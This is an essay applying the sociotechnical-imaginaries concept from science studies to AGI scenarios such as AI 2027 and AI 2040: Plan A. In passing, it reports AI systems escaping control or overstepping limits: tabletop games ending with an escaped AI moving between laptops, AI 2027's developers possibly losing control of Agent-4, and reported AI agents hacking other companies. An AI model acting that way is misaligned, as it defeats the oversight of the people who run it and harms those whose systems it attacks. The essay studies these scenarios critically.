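# Sociotechnical Imaginaries in AGI Forecasting Scenarios

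## What a sociotechnical imaginary is

A sociotechnical imaginary is a shared vision of a good future society that people expect to reach through advances in science and technology, and that their institutions have already begun to act on. The term comes from science and technology studies (STS), which examines how technical work and the rest of social life affect each other. Sheila Jasanoff and Sang-Hyun Kim introduced it in 2009 in a study of nuclear power. Researchers in STS and neighboring fields have since used it to study energy, medicine, smart cities and the internet. Some now apply it to scenarios such as AI 2027 and AI 2040: Plan A, which describe in detail how advanced AI might arrive and what would follow.

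Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do most or all of the intellectual work people do, though authors set different thresholds. Superintelligence is AI that outperforms the best human experts at virtually every task. An intelligence explosion is a rapid gain in AI capability caused by AI systems doing the research that improves AI.

"Imaginary" is more familiar as an adjective, as in "imaginary friends", than as a noun, as Nerlich and Morris (2015) remark in *Imagining imaginaries*. The noun goes back to the philosopher Cornelius Castoriadis, who argued that a society exists only because its members collectively imagine it in certain ways. According to Matthew Paskins's (2017) review of Jasanoff's book for the British Society for Literature and Science (BSLS), she thought that social theorists who followed Castoriadis said almost nothing about technology. Scholars in her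 own field, STS, knew a great deal about scientists but rather less about the governments and publics that promote or receive what scientists make.

### Nuclear power in two countries

Jasanoff and Kim (2009), in *Containing the Atom*, compared how the United States and South Korea developed and regulated nuclear power. People in both countries had long linked nuclear power with nationhood, but the two countries differed over what it would do for the nation. The American government presented itself as the responsible regulator of a technology that might run out of control, and the key word was "containment". In South Korea the dominant idea was "atoms for development", which the state took from abroad and worked into its own scientific, technological and political practice.

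Jasanoff and Kim found that the two governments responded very differently to the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in 1979, the Chernobyl disaster of 1986 and the spread of the anti-nuclear movement. They trace the difference to the two visions. Presumably, if the government's job is to contain a dangerous technology, an accident would cast doubt on the regulator, and the natural response would be to ask for more control. A country that has nuclear power in order to develop would lose some of that development by giving it up, and an accident on another continent would be a weak reason to do that.

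The two countries' different visions may not have caused their different policies, because the United States and South Korea also differed in many other ways in those decades, including wealth and form of government. According to *Methodological Pointers*, from Jasanoff's STS Program at Harvard, interpretive comparison need not aim at causal claims that hold across cases. Its main use is to bring out what people in one place take for granted. For example, an American who has only heard nuclear power discussed as a hazard to regulate may not notice that it can be discussed differently until someone describes how Koreans discuss it.

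A second Korean case better shows how attached people can become to such a vision. *Sociotechnical Imaginaries and Science and Technology Policy*, a research proposal by Jasanoff, Kim and Sperling for a project that began in 2007, recalls the fall of Hwang Woo-Suk, a celebrated cloning researcher who claimed to have made 11 lines of stem cells matched to individual patients. Scientists abroad greeted this as a medical breakthrough, while Koreans saw it above all as a demonstration that their country could do world-class science and build its next growth industries on it. Hwang was then found to have fabricated results and broken ethical rules. In one poll afterwards, nearly 70 percent of South Koreans still wanted to give his team a second chance, provided the team really had the "indigenous technology" to produce early human embryos by cloning.

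Jasanoff and colleagues argue that Koreans judged the misconduct in light of a national aspiration rather than overlooking it. One poll with a condition built into its question is weak evidence for this, and ordinary national pride might explain the answers just as well. But the condition, that the technology be indigenous, suggests that the pollster expected the public to care whose technology it was.

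### How the definition changed

The definition went through three versions. In the research proposal, an imaginary consists of "imagined forms of social life and social order" that center on innovative scientific or technological projects. The 2009 article narrows this to "collectively imagined" forms of life that appear in "the design and fulfilment of nation-specific scientific and / or technological projects". Under that definition, a company's vision of the future does not count as an imaginary, except perhaps as part of a national one.

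The definition most people now use comes from *Dreamscapes of Modernity* (Jasanoff and Kim, 2015), the essay collection that Paskins reviewed. In her introduction, Jasanoff redefined imaginaries as "collectively held, institutionally stabilized, and publicly performed visions of desirable futures". These visions are motivated by shared understandings of social life and of a social order "attainable through, and supportive of, advances in science and technology".

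The new definition no longer limits imaginaries to nations, so corporations, social movements and professional societies can have them too. Without this change, nobody could apply the concept to a vision from an AI company or a small research group. The collection includes a chapter on the agricultural company Syngenta and its genetically modified "golden rice", though most chapters still deal with particular countries, as Paskins notes. Jasanoff later applied the concept on a larger scale as well. *Renewing the Future*, which she wrote with Simmet, calls sustainability a "grand sociotechnical imaginary" addressed to the whole human species.

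But the 2015 definition is also stricter than the 2009 one. It admits more kinds of group, but requires that their visions be established in institutions and performed in public. It also adds the word "desirable", although Jasanoff and Kim had already written in 2009, outside the defining sentence, that imaginaries project what is good and worth attaining for a political community.

Later authors sometimes credit the 2015 wording to the 2009 article. The 2009 definition, which Nerlich and Morris quote with its page number, does not mention performance or stable institutions. *Shaping the future*, a literature review by Hendriks, Karhunmaa and Delvenne (2025), counts 1,823 publications that had cited one or both of the founding works by December 2021. Even this review, which quotes the 2015 definition with the right date, credits "collectively held and publicly performed visions" to both works.

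### The parts of the 2015 definition

A sociotechnical imaginary is held collectively, so one person's vision does not qualify, however detailed it is. The Harvard STS Program's *Frequently Asked Questions about Sociotechnical Imaginaries* requires that a vision "take hold in other minds" and that people start working to make it real. One chapter of *Dreamscapes of Modernity* traces this change in the case of Cecil Rhodes, the mining magnate and colonial politician, whose personal scheme for southern Africa combined mines, farms and buildings designed to keep people apart. Others took it up, and it became a collective imaginary that gave the racist state of the twentieth century its infrastructure.

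An imaginary can be collectively held without everyone sharing it. Between 2003 and 2005, the residents of Buan, a rural town in South Korea, fought over a plan to put a nuclear waste repository there. *A Site of Bounded Imaginaries*, a later study of the dispute, found that the residents' own ideas about a good future stayed at the margins of national nuclear policy. Rudek (2021), in *Capturing the invisible. Sociotechnical imaginaries of energy. The critical overview*, points out that Jasanoff and Kim allow for such alternatives but do not explain why one vision becomes dominant and another does not.

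A vision is *institutionally stabilized* when it is built into things that outlast enthusiasm, such as agencies, budgets, laws and buildings. Many visions never reach this stage, or reach it only partly. Hendriks and colleagues describe research by Christiansen and Carton on negative emissions technologies in Sweden, which remove carbon dioxide from the atmosphere. Technical experts and some policymakers strongly backed these technologies, but the wider society never really took to the idea, and the vision stayed in an early, unsettled state. STS scholars use the term "vanguard vision" for a vision that a small group promotes but that still lacks wide acceptance.

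A sociotechnical imaginary is *publicly performed*, sometimes as theater but also in many other ways. When a public computer center opened in Rwanda, schoolchildren sang a song and put on a comic skit, which they had written, about how computers would transform their lives. This example comes from a chapter on President Paul Kagame's attempt to use information technology to help rebuild the country after the genocide. The children were acting out the government's picture of the future, in which they had roles. Officials also perform a vision when they fund a reactor program, lay cables or suppress the people who object. Jasanoff and Kim were more interested in acts of this kind than in language.

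*Desirable* means desirable to the people who hold the vision. Rhodes wanted the order he planned, and a scholar can call it an imaginary without endorsing it. A story of disaster can also express an imaginary, which matters for the study of AI scenarios because some of them end in catastrophe. Jasanoff and Kim make room for "resistance against the undesirable", in a passage that Rudek quotes, and their 2009 article mentions warnings about innovation that goes too far or too fast. The reader of a disaster story has to work out what good order its writers hope to protect.

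*Attainable through, and supportive of, advances in science and technology* means that people expect technology to help bring about the society they want, and that this vision in turn encourages support for technology. Kagame's government expected information technology to become the main source of jobs and wealth, which gave it good reason to pay for more networks and training. The clause is loose enough to include visions that reject particular technologies. *Dreamscapes of Modernity* has a chapter on Austria, where keeping out certain technologies, including nuclear power, became part of the national identity.

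The clause draws on Jasanoff's older idea of co-production, in which people make scientific and technical knowledge and social order together, and each shapes the other. Jasanoff and Simmet describe it as "the simultaneous production of natural and social order". In a nuclear program, for instance, the safety regulator gets its authority from what engineers know about how reactors fail, and the regulator's demands influence which failures the engineers study next.

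### Policies, ideologies, fantasies and forecasts

The Harvard STS Program's *The Sociotechnical Imaginaries Project* describes imaginaries as less explicit, less tied to a single issue, less goal-directed and less politically accountable than policy agendas. A licensing rule for reactors, for example, is a policy, with a text, a date and an official who must answer for it. Behind the rule is a conviction that government exists to contain the dangers of nuclear power, which no legislature had to vote on. Imaginaries are therefore harder to find and to argue with than policies.

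Sociotechnical imaginaries are closest to ideologies, and the line between the two is not sharp. Nationalism is an ideology, a general set of beliefs about who belongs together and who should rule, and a person can be a nationalist without picturing any technology. "Atoms for development" drew on Korean nationalism but added reactors and a future in which they had helped to make the country modern. A critic who dislikes such a vision may call it just an ideology, which leaves out the technology and the imagined future.

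*Frankenstein* was a single author's fantasy when Mary Shelley wrote it. Over two centuries, her readers made it a common way of talking about technology out of control, so that opponents of genetically modified crops could say "Frankenfoods" and be understood. The Harvard STS Program uses the novel to show that a work of art can enter a shared imaginary. For this to happen, other people had to take up the novel, but its text did not have to change.

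A forecast is a claim about what will happen, with a stated or implied probability. An example is "Nuclear plants will supply a third of this country's electricity in 2040," which anybody can check in 2040. An imaginary includes expectations like this, and Jasanoff and colleagues call imaginaries both "at once descriptive of attainable futures" and prescriptive of the futures people ought to attain. So people may still hold an imaginary after a predicted date is missed. In 2000 the European Union's leaders resolved to make it the world's most competitive knowledge economy by 2010. Well before the deadline, many Europeans suspected that the goal was mostly rhetoric and would not be met, while governments in Asia were energetically pursuing the same idea.

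The same holds when a forecast succeeds. If every date in AI 2027 proved correct, that would be strong evidence of its authors' forecasting skill, but it would not show whether the society they describe is worth having or who had a say in choosing it.

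## The AGI scenarios and how they were written

Four texts published between 2021 and 2026 describe the arrival of AGI in enough detail to show what kind of society their authors take for granted. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former governance researcher at OpenAI, wrote *What 2026 looks like* alone, and later wrote *AI 2027* and *AI 2040: Plan A* with colleagues. Leopold Aschenbrenner, another former OpenAI employee, wrote *Situational Awareness*. *AI 2027* is a forecast, *Plan A* is mainly a recommendation, and *Situational Awareness* is closer to a long argument than to a story.

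### What 2026 looks like

Kokotajlo posted *What 2026 looks like* in August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT was released. He wrote it for a workshop on "vignettes", short stories about the future of AI. According to the announcement, *Vignettes Workshop (AI Impacts)*, he and Katja Grace organized the workshop with support from his employer, the Center on Long-Term Risk.

He wrote a history of 2022, treated it as if it had happened, wrote a history of 2023 on that basis, and so on. He argued that most authors know their ending and arrange the story to reach it, whereas real events run from past to future. He also thought that serious discussion of AI was too abstract. He quoted the AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris, who wanted somebody to write down what world GDP would be in every year until an intelligence explosion. Shlegeris admitted that he could only do this himself for a "ridiculously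 fast takeoff".

The plot is tamer than those of the later scenarios. Chatbots become popular but stay unreliable, and the excitement fades in 2024 when many products disappoint. In 2025 AI learns to play Diplomacy, a board game of negotiation and betrayal, at the level of human experts. AI assistants begin to do profitable work in 2026. Meanwhile, political campaigns, companies and governments use AI to produce propaganda, until the internet has split into territories controlled by the Western left, the Western right, the Chinese Communist Party and Putin.

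Kokotajlo said that he had to "make a bunch of stuff up", and he expected real events to diverge from his story quickly. In *Introducing AI 2027*, his later co-author Scott Alexander judged that he had got nearly everything right. The exceptions were that American limits on chip exports and AI's success at Diplomacy both came in 2022, earlier than in the story, and that the wave of AI propaganda did not come. Even by Alexander's friendly assessment, Kokotajlo predicted the technology better than its effects on society, since propaganda was the main social change in the story.

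Kokotajlo meant to continue the story until it reached "singularity/extinction/utopia/etc." He then joined OpenAI, which according to Alexander limited how much he could speculate in public, and the sequel had to wait until he left in 2024.

### Situational Awareness

Aschenbrenner wrote *Situational Awareness* (2024) for people who had not noticed what he thought was coming. He guessed that "a few hundred people", most of them in San Francisco and the AI labs, understood the situation, and he counted himself among them. Axios, in *Leopold Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness"* (2024), reported that the series runs to 165 pages and about 50,000 words, and called it useful but heavily reliant on speculation.

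Aschenbrenner begins with trend lines, which he measures in orders of magnitude, or factors of ten. He estimates that the computing power behind leading models grows by about half an order of magnitude a year, and that algorithms become more efficient at about the same rate. Together these amount to about a tenfold increase each year, or ten-thousandfold in four years. He adds the gains from "unhobbling", such as turning a chatbot into an agent that can carry out tasks. By his comparison, AI went from the level of a preschooler to that of a smart high-schooler in the four years from GPT-2 to GPT-4. He expects another jump of that size by 2027, and therefore considers it "strikingly plausible" that AGI, meaning AI at about the human level, will arrive by then.

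He thinks hundreds of millions of AGIs could then do AI research, fitting a decade of algorithmic progress (five or more orders of magnitude) into a year or less and producing superintelligence. The later essays cover what he expects to accompany this: trillion-dollar data centers, weak security at the labs, the unsolved problem of controlling superintelligence, competition with China, and an American government AGI project by 2027 or 2028.

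Aschenbrenner lists his sources as public information, his own ideas, general knowledge of the field and "SF-gossip". He thanks several AI researchers and dedicates the series to Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI. He launched an AGI investment fund alongside the series, as The New Atlantis reported in *Gaining Situational Awareness About the Coming Artificial General Intelligence*. This gave him a financial interest in persuading investors, though someone who sincerely expected AGI by 2027 might well start such a fund.

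### AI 2027

After leaving OpenAI, Kokotajlo founded a nonprofit, the AI Futures Project, to write the sequel to his 2021 essay. The sequel, *AI 2027*, came out on 3 April 2025. *AI 2027* gives its goal as "predictive accuracy" and denies being a "recommendation or exhortation". It also expresses the hope of starting a conversation about "how to steer toward positive futures", so it was meant to affect what people do.

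The story follows OpenBrain, a fictional American company that builds AI mainly to speed up its own AI research. By early 2026 its models let it make algorithmic progress 50 percent faster than it would without them. In January 2027 a new model, Agent-2, can triple the pace, and a later one, Agent-4, multiplies it by 50. China pulls its researchers together and steals an American model. During 2027 the AIs go from doing most of a research engineer's job to outperforming all humans at everything. OpenBrain must then decide whether to continue with a system it cannot be sure is safe, and the story splits into a "race" ending and a "slowdown" ending.

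Kokotajlo wrote the content with Eli Lifland, a highly ranked competitive forecaster; Thomas Larsen, who had founded the Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group; and Romeo Dean, a computer science student at Harvard. Alexander, a well-known blogger, rewrote their text in a livelier style.

Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) wrote *AI 2027* much as Kokotajlo had worked in 2021. In the foreword to the PDF, they explain that they kept asking themselves "what would happen next". They wrote the period up to mid-2025, then the following one, and so on until they reached an ending. Then they threw the draft away and started again, "many times", until they found the story plausible.

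The race ending came out of this process, and AI 2027 says that it was not an outcome they had been aiming for. The slowdown branch was written afterwards to show a more hopeful path from roughly the same starting point. The race ending was meant to show what would happen, while the slowdown ending seems meant to show what would have to happen for things to go better. That is close to the backwards writing that Kokotajlo had warned against, although the hopeful branch also went through several versions. It is therefore probably a mistake to read the two endings as equally likely outcomes of a single forecast.

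### The exercises and the reviewers

*AI 2027* also drew on about 25 tabletop exercises, role-playing games in which each player acts for a company, a government or the AIs. The AI Futures Project's *About Us* page describes a four-hour game for 8 to 14 people. The game starts in the scenario's April 2027, when an American company has just built an AI that codes better than any human and China has stolen a copy. Past players include researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, congressional staffers and journalists.

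AI 2027 reports on its front page that over 100 people gave feedback on the scenario, including dozens of experts in AI governance and dozens in technical work. The *About Us* page gives the number of reviewers as "hundreds", and the project does not explain the difference. That page also mentions "more than a dozen" exercises that fed into the scenario. By either count, far more people commented on AI 2027 than on most policy reports.

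Nearly 80 reviewers agreed to be thanked by name. They include Yoshua Bengio, one of the founders of modern AI, the economist Anton Korinek, the philosopher William MacAskill, and Gary Marcus, a prominent skeptic about current AI. These reviewers do not necessarily agree with the project, and Marcus's inclusion suggests that the project team sought some criticism. FutureSearch, a forecasting company, also made independent forecasts for the project.

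Still, several people were involved in more than one of the texts. Shlegeris, whose wish for a detailed trajectory Kokotajlo quoted in 2021, is among the named reviewers. Aschenbrenner thanks Carl Shulman and Holden Karnofsky for discussions that shaped *Situational Awareness*, and the AI Futures Project thanks both men too. Ryan Greenblatt reviewed AI 2027 and then became a co-author of Plan A. Some overlap is to be expected, since few people think about AGI for a living. But when two of the texts agree, for example that AGI could plausibly arrive by 2027, a reader should not treat them as independent sources.

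### AI 2040: Plan A

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040: Plan A* followed on 9 July 2026. Larsen was the lead author, with Dean, Brendan Halstead, Lifland, Greenblatt and Kokotajlo. In the post that launched *AI 2040*, Kokotajlo, Larsen and colleagues (2026) say they spent most of their time on the scenario for a year. They consulted experts at American AI companies, policymakers and national security specialists, and again ran tabletop exercises.

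In the story, AI is the leading issue in the 2028 American election. In 2029 the United States and China agree not to race to superintelligence, and development stops for about six months while they set up ways to check on each other. Without the deal, AI would have fully automated AI research in 2030. Instead it improves slowly and in the open, and in the mid-2030s the countries hold it at about the level of the best human experts. By 2036 or 2037 only 8 percent of Americans have jobs, and the rest live well on a "citizens' dividend". Large numbers of AIs work on alignment, the problem of making AI systems reliably pursue the goals people intend. Superintelligence arrives in 2040.

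*Plan A* describes itself as "primarily a recommendation, not a prediction". Its authors do not expect governments to adopt the plan, but they present what follows its adoption as their real forecast. Alexander contributed some writing but chose not to be listed as an author. In *Introducing Plan A*, he writes that America makes only good choices in the scenario, while everyone else behaves naturally and tries to thwart America when doing so benefits them.

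The two parts are not always easy to tell apart. In *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, a podcast interview by the careers organization 80,000 Hours, Kokotajlo said that readers should take everything as a prediction except the main recommendations, which are listed in a supplement. He conceded that there are gray areas and that the authors could have been clearer.

The authors put the chance of Plan A, or something like it, at 5 to 20 percent. Most of their predictions for the 2030s depend on a deal, so if there is no deal, those predictions cannot be tested. Readers can still check some parts, such as the assumptions about computing power or economic growth, but they cannot compare Plan A with events date by date, as they can with AI 2027.

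The authors set their plan against four others, each with a short scenario of its own:

- **Plan D**, for "default" or "do nothing": the companies automate AI research as fast as they can, and the government helps them in order to beat China.
- **Plan C**, "burn the lead": the United States still races, but spends its lead of a few months on safety measures.
- **Plan B**: the same as Plan C, except that the United States also tries to hold China back, perhaps by sabotage.
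- **Plan S**, "shut it all down": governments halt the development of more advanced AI.

Plan A is supposed to be the best of the five, and its writers call it the "least bad plan" they know of. In the short scenarios for B, C and D, talks with China fail because the United States will not let China verify American compliance. The writers chose this outcome, and it makes these plans look worse than they might if the talks went differently. Tóth Csaba, a reader who otherwise admired the scenario, commented under the launch post that the list lacked an obvious option, in which the American government simply takes over the AI companies. Kokotajlo says there were too many possible deals to fit into one chart.

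### Scenario scrutiny

Plan A is also an example of a method the AI Futures Project wants others to use. Its *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy* proposes that anyone with a plan for AI try to write a detailed, plausible story in which the plan makes the world better. The group thinks most plans would fail this test. The writer has to keep asking what happens next, and whether every actor in the story is doing what best serves its interests.

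Some proposals turn out to have little content. A person who calls for "democratic, multinational development of AGI" may have no idea what that would involve until they try to write it down. Other proposals depend on a bad analogy. Retraining programs have helped workers when machines took over particular jobs, but if AI can do all knowledge work and is learning manual work too, the writer has to say what workers would retrain for. "Beat China" raises the question, borrowed from the essayist Gwern, of what the winner would do with a one-year lead.

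The authors' best evidence that the method works comes from their own drafts. They wanted the United States and China in their scenario to agree on a pause before AI could code better than any human. When they tried to write this, they saw that the two countries could hardly trust a deal that neither could verify, and that much of the technology for verifying it did not exist. So they added a crash program earlier in the story to develop that technology, and they also changed their real policy priorities. They could easily have missed this problem if they had only written a list of policy principles.

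They admit that passing the test is not enough. A construction firm must submit a blueprint to win a contract, but submitting one does not entitle it to the contract. They also list three drawbacks: readers can't tell from a story which parts the writer is sure about, a busy official may not have time to read it, and writing it may leave the author too confident. People tend to judge an event more likely when they can easily imagine it, which psychologists call the simulation heuristic, and someone who has spent a year writing about a future has imagined it in more detail than most people have.

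A reader of the post also objected that leaders such as Donald Trump often act from ego or whim, so a writer who has every country follow its interests may get politics badly wrong. The authors had partly allowed for this by asking writers to explain why an actor fails to follow its interests. But motives such as feeling insulted are hard to plan for, and a writer who used them often could justify almost any plot.

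A more basic limit is that the result of testing a policy against a scenario depends on which scenario the tester picks. The paper tests legal liability, which would make AI companies pay for the harm they cause, at the point in AI 2027 when OpenBrain may be losing control of Agent-4 and its Chinese rival is two months behind. Liability does nothing useful there. The paper acknowledges that someone who worries mainly about criminals misusing AI would choose another scenario, in which liability might do a lot of good. A proposal's failure in AI 2027 therefore counts against it only if that scenario is roughly right.

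Scenario planning, an older practice, deals with this by using several futures at once. *Scenario planning for AI x-risk*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes it as a way to compare strategies across a range of plausible futures when nobody can forecast well. GO-Science, the British government's science office, did this in *AI Scenarios 2030*, as did the Centre for Future Generations in Europe. The AI Futures Project distinguishes scenario planning, which explores what might happen, from scenario scrutiny, which strengthens a single plan.

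### What the writers and players can discover

The exercises sometimes produce events that nobody planned. By July 2026 the project had run about 100, and Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that three or four had ended in much the same situation. An AI had escaped and was moving between collections of laptops. Frightened governments had shut down most data centers and begun to rebuild under joint control, while the United States or China, or both, ran a small secret project. Separate groups of players arrived at this outcome, which is a reason to take it seriously as a possibility, but weak evidence of how probable it is, since the other 96 or so games ended differently.

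For the main story, the games are much weaker evidence. Kokotajlo said that they usually turn out like AI 2027, which he called no coincidence because some of them were part of the research for it. Most also start from the situation in AI 2027, or from the same situation moved to a later year, so they don't test whether AI reaches that point. The project starts them there because April 2027 was the last moment in the story that felt "anywhere close to a robust prediction". That is sensible for a four-hour game, but it means the games could only inform the part of the story after that point.

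The games also cannot show whether advanced AI would turn against people, because the person who plays the AIs decides whether they are aligned. The ten or so games about Plan A have gone much better on average, but in those games the United States and China have already agreed informally that they want such a deal, which many critics would say is the hardest part.

The games' results also depend on who plays. A researcher from OpenAI can probably say how an AI company would react to a security breach, and a congressional staffer can say how Congress would respond. The project's examples of past players include nobody from the Chinese government or a Chinese company. If the people playing China are mostly American, the games show what well-informed Americans expect China to do, and running more games wouldn't correct a mistake they all share. The same goes for the reviewers. Jasanoff's program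 at Harvard hopes to bring out shared assumptions of this kind by comparing countries.

*Plan A: Suggestions For Further Work* (Larsen, 2026) calls US governance a part of the scenario about which the team is especially uncertain, and one further outside its expertise. Kokotajlo now wishes that the story had America regulate its own companies before approaching China, which he considers both more plausible and a better strategy. He credits this change of mind mostly to feedback from various people, so outsiders apparently noticed a problem that a year of drafting and about ten games had not resolved.

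The project has tried to attract more criticism of this kind. When it published AI 2027, it offered $100 to anyone who found an error, at least $250 to anyone who changed the authors' minds on an important forecast, and $2,500 for a high-quality alternative scenario. Larsen now wants a large set of competing scenarios and suggests an indefinite halt, domestic regulation first, limits on computer chips, and a single international AI project modeled on CERN, the European physics laboratory. Some critics of Plan A would prefer these alternatives, but all four are ways to manage the same intelligence explosion. A writer who doubts that one is coming would have to start from a different premise.

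## Whether AGI scenarios meet the definition of an imaginary

Neither AI 2027 nor Plan A can itself be a sociotechnical imaginary, because each is a text and an imaginary is something people hold. But a text can express an imaginary or help to start one, as *Frankenstein* did. Someone might reject the plot of AI 2027 and still share a broader belief behind it, for example that AGI is coming soon and that whoever controls it will control much else. The 2015 definition might fit that belief even if it does not fit the particular future in either scenario.

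### Who holds the vision

The definition sets no minimum number of people who must share an imaginary. The Harvard STS Program lists the Gates Foundation, Apple and Greenpeace among institutions with their own imaginaries, and suggests that people who lead institutions or social movements may be especially good at creating them. So a nonprofit with a handful of writers could start one, but other people have to take it up.

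AI 2027 drew attention in technology and politics around the world, according to Semafor's *A new plan emerges for AI apocalypse avoidance*. That attention doesn't show agreement, since many people read a frightening story without accepting its dates or its politics.

Some of the best evidence that Plan A does not express a collective vision comes from its supporters. In *Introducing Plan A*, Alexander complains that nobody has a plan and that people "can't even visualize what AI going well could look like". If he is right, there was no shared picture of a good AI future for Plan A to express, and Plan A was an attempt to supply one. He exaggerates, since the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic had both published essays about very good AI futures, but those futures were different. The day after Plan A came out, Larsen linked to six other proposals, including ones from OpenAI, the White House and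 Aschenbrenner.

Stephen Hilgartner's 2015 work on synthetic biology introduced the term "vanguard vision" for a vision that a small group promotes but that isn't yet widely accepted. The term fits Plan A very well, because Alexander and Kokotajlo are both preparing for acceptance they don't have yet. Alexander says the plan is meant as a "floor", so that when a politician proposes a ban on data centers or a retraining program, voters ask whether that politician has a vision at least as good. Croatian site tportal's *Autor zlokobnog scenarija 'AI 2027' sada ima plan za 'spas čovječanstva'* reported that Kokotajlo expects an American president to panic about AI one day and hopes that terms like "Plan A" will already be part of the public debate by then.

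The term "vanguard" fits AI 2027 badly, because a vanguard wants its future to happen. The AI Futures Project now summarizes AI 2027 as a prediction of "either extinction or irreversible concentration of power", which suggests its authors do not consider even the slowdown ending good. They want people to believe this future is likely so that they will prevent it.

Some scholars use "vanguard vision" more broadly. Barkett (2026), in *The Compulsory Imaginary*, applies it to those closest to a technology, who claim the authority to say which futures are possible. His examples are the essays by the two chief executives. He argues that their claims carry weight because their companies are building the systems they describe, and that the same claims from an anonymous blogger would carry none. Kokotajlo and his colleagues fall between these two cases. Kokotajlo used to work at OpenAI, but the group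 cannot decide what any company builds, and much of its authority rests on his forecasting record. It could lose that authority by being wrong more easily than a chief executive could.

Jasanoff says a vision must be "communally adopted" to count as an imaginary. Carrigan, in *The voyages of concepts*, finds this criterion nearly circular. People influence one another until many of them hold similar views, and at some unspecified point the scholar calls the result communal. He suspects that the label adds nothing to the fact that the idea has spread.

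This is a fair objection, though it doesn't help Plan A qualify, which was three months old in October 2026 and had no government behind it. The objection matters more for the broader belief that AGI is near. Companies that want to build AGI quickly and campaigners who want to stop them may share that belief and agree on little else. Carrigan thinks the concept doesn't deal well with such disagreements within a single imaginary, but Hendriks and colleagues say imaginaries need not contain a unified set of values. Their view lets the concept cover this case, but it also makes it harder to tell where one imaginary ends and the next begins.

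### Signs of uptake in government

Institutions usually settle on a vision by working with it repeatedly. Hendriks and colleagues describe Trautmansdorff and Felt's study of digital border controls in Europe, in which officials and engineers made a vision more solid through successive experiments and projects. For AI 2027 or Plan A, comparable evidence would be an inspection agency, a budget for verifying an agreement, or a law that borrowed the plan's rules.

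The evidence for AGI scenarios is much thinner so far. Vice President J.D. Vance said in 2025 that he had read AI 2027 and was worried, according to tportal. It is rare for a small nonprofit's long scenario about the end of human control to reach a vice president. But his remark didn't commit the government to anything, and he also worried that a pause might hurt America in its competition with China. Some readers concluded that AI 2027 had failed to persuade him, while others were impressed that he would discuss a pause at all. He could take the danger seriously without adopting its authors' view of what to do about it.

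The White House Accord on Super Intelligence looks like stronger evidence at first. President Trump and six technology executives signed it on 29 September 2026. According to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord*, the accord calls for companies to monitor their models, have an internal team check that monitoring, bring in an outside auditor and put a board committee in charge of oversight. Trump also directed government agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", a term central to both scenarios.

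However, the government could have picked up the word from many sources. The philosopher Nick Bostrom published *Superintelligence* in 2014, and AI companies had used the term for years. Free Press Journal's *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord* also points out that the accord uses the new term only in its title, and that Trump's rebranding stretches it to cover today's AI. A mail-sorting program that an agency used to call AI would now be called super intelligence. The scenarios depend on distinguishing such a program from a system that outperforms every human expert.

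The accord's terms also differ from Plan A's. In Plan A, companies must make all their AI research public, governments enforce the limits, and superintelligence waits until 2040. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summarizes the accord's terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." If the accord helps stabilize any vision, it is one in which companies build superintelligence quickly and supervise themselves. Even that support is weak, because the accord is voluntary and legally unenforceable, though its signatories left open the possibility of making its measures law. Nothing in these reports shows that either scenario influenced the accord. Hindustan Times instead connects it with recent incidents in which AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic hacked other companies.

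Both scenarios do better on public performance. The columnist Ross Douthat interviewed Kokotajlo about AI 2027 on the podcast Interesting Times and introduced him as "herald of the apocalypse". Congressional staffers have acted out versions of the story in the tabletop exercises, somewhat as the Rwandan schoolchildren acted out theirs, though the children performed at a computer center that had actually opened. The Harvard STS Program says that imaginaries are "not mainly defined by discourse" and often go with the exercise of state power. By that standard, a podcast and a four-hour game are rather weak performances, weaker than a signing ceremony at the White House.

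### Whether a warning can be an imaginary

The word "desirable" in Jasanoff's definition seems to rule out AI 2027, which describes a future its authors fear. Futures Garden's *Sociotechnical Imaginaries from Jasanoff* explains that she chose the word because she thinks efforts to build new technological futures begin with "positive visions of social progress". In her view, fears accompany these visions, but the wish for something better comes first.

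Her allowance for "resistance against the undesirable" comes from a looser definition later in the same 2015 introduction, which CASTAC (2024), a group of anthropologists of technology, quotes. That definition also omits "institutionally stabilized", the requirement that is hardest for the scenarios to meet. A scholar who wants to argue that AI 2027 is an imaginary would have a stronger case using the looser definition, but should state which one they are using.

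Researchers in Vienna have studied this kind of resistance as "reverse sociotechnical imaginaries", according to the Harvard STS Program's *Imaginaries Work at Other Institutions*. Austrians kept out nuclear power and genetically modified food, and this refusal gave them a positive idea of what kind of nation Austria was.

AI 2027 contains much less of this. It describes outcomes to fear, from which a reader can infer a preference for humans staying in control and no small group ruling everyone else. But almost any warning implies that its author values whatever is under threat. If that were enough, even a leaflet about house fires would express an imaginary. Jasanoff's looser wording therefore makes AI 2027 eligible, but whether it qualifies depends mostly on the definition's other clauses.

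Plan A meets the requirement that an imaginary present a desirable future. The AI Futures Project calls it "our positive vision for what should happen instead", and it describes the good society at length. It also meets the clause about science and technology, because it would delay superintelligence but still build it, and AI makes people rich in the meantime. "We're not exactly de-growthers," Kokotajlo told Semafor. Austria's refusal of nuclear power is therefore a poor comparison, since Plan A doesn't reject the technology.

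A better example of an imaginary is the American idea of nuclear "containment". In Plan A, governments inspect AI companies and enter a regime of "mutually assured compute destruction", a phrase adapted from Cold War nuclear strategy. The specific plan may be new and have few supporters, but an American official would probably recognize the kind of order it describes, and that familiarity may make the plan seem more plausible.

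### Expectations and fictional expectations

The sociology of expectations studies how claims about a future technology affect what people do now. Mads Borup and colleagues (2006, quoted in Hendriks et al.) define expectations as "real-time representations of future technological situations and capabilities". People use them to attract attention, justify investments and get others to work toward the same goal. A promising claim that attracts enough money and talent may help bring about what it predicts.

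Hendriks and colleagues illustrate the difference between expectations and imaginaries with Meyer's study of "Industry 4.0", a German program to digitize manufacturing. Industry associations raised expectations by telling companies about gains such as more efficient processes, which helped the companies justify particular purchases. The imaginary was the larger picture of Germany as a competitive industrial nation, which no single purchase could fulfill.

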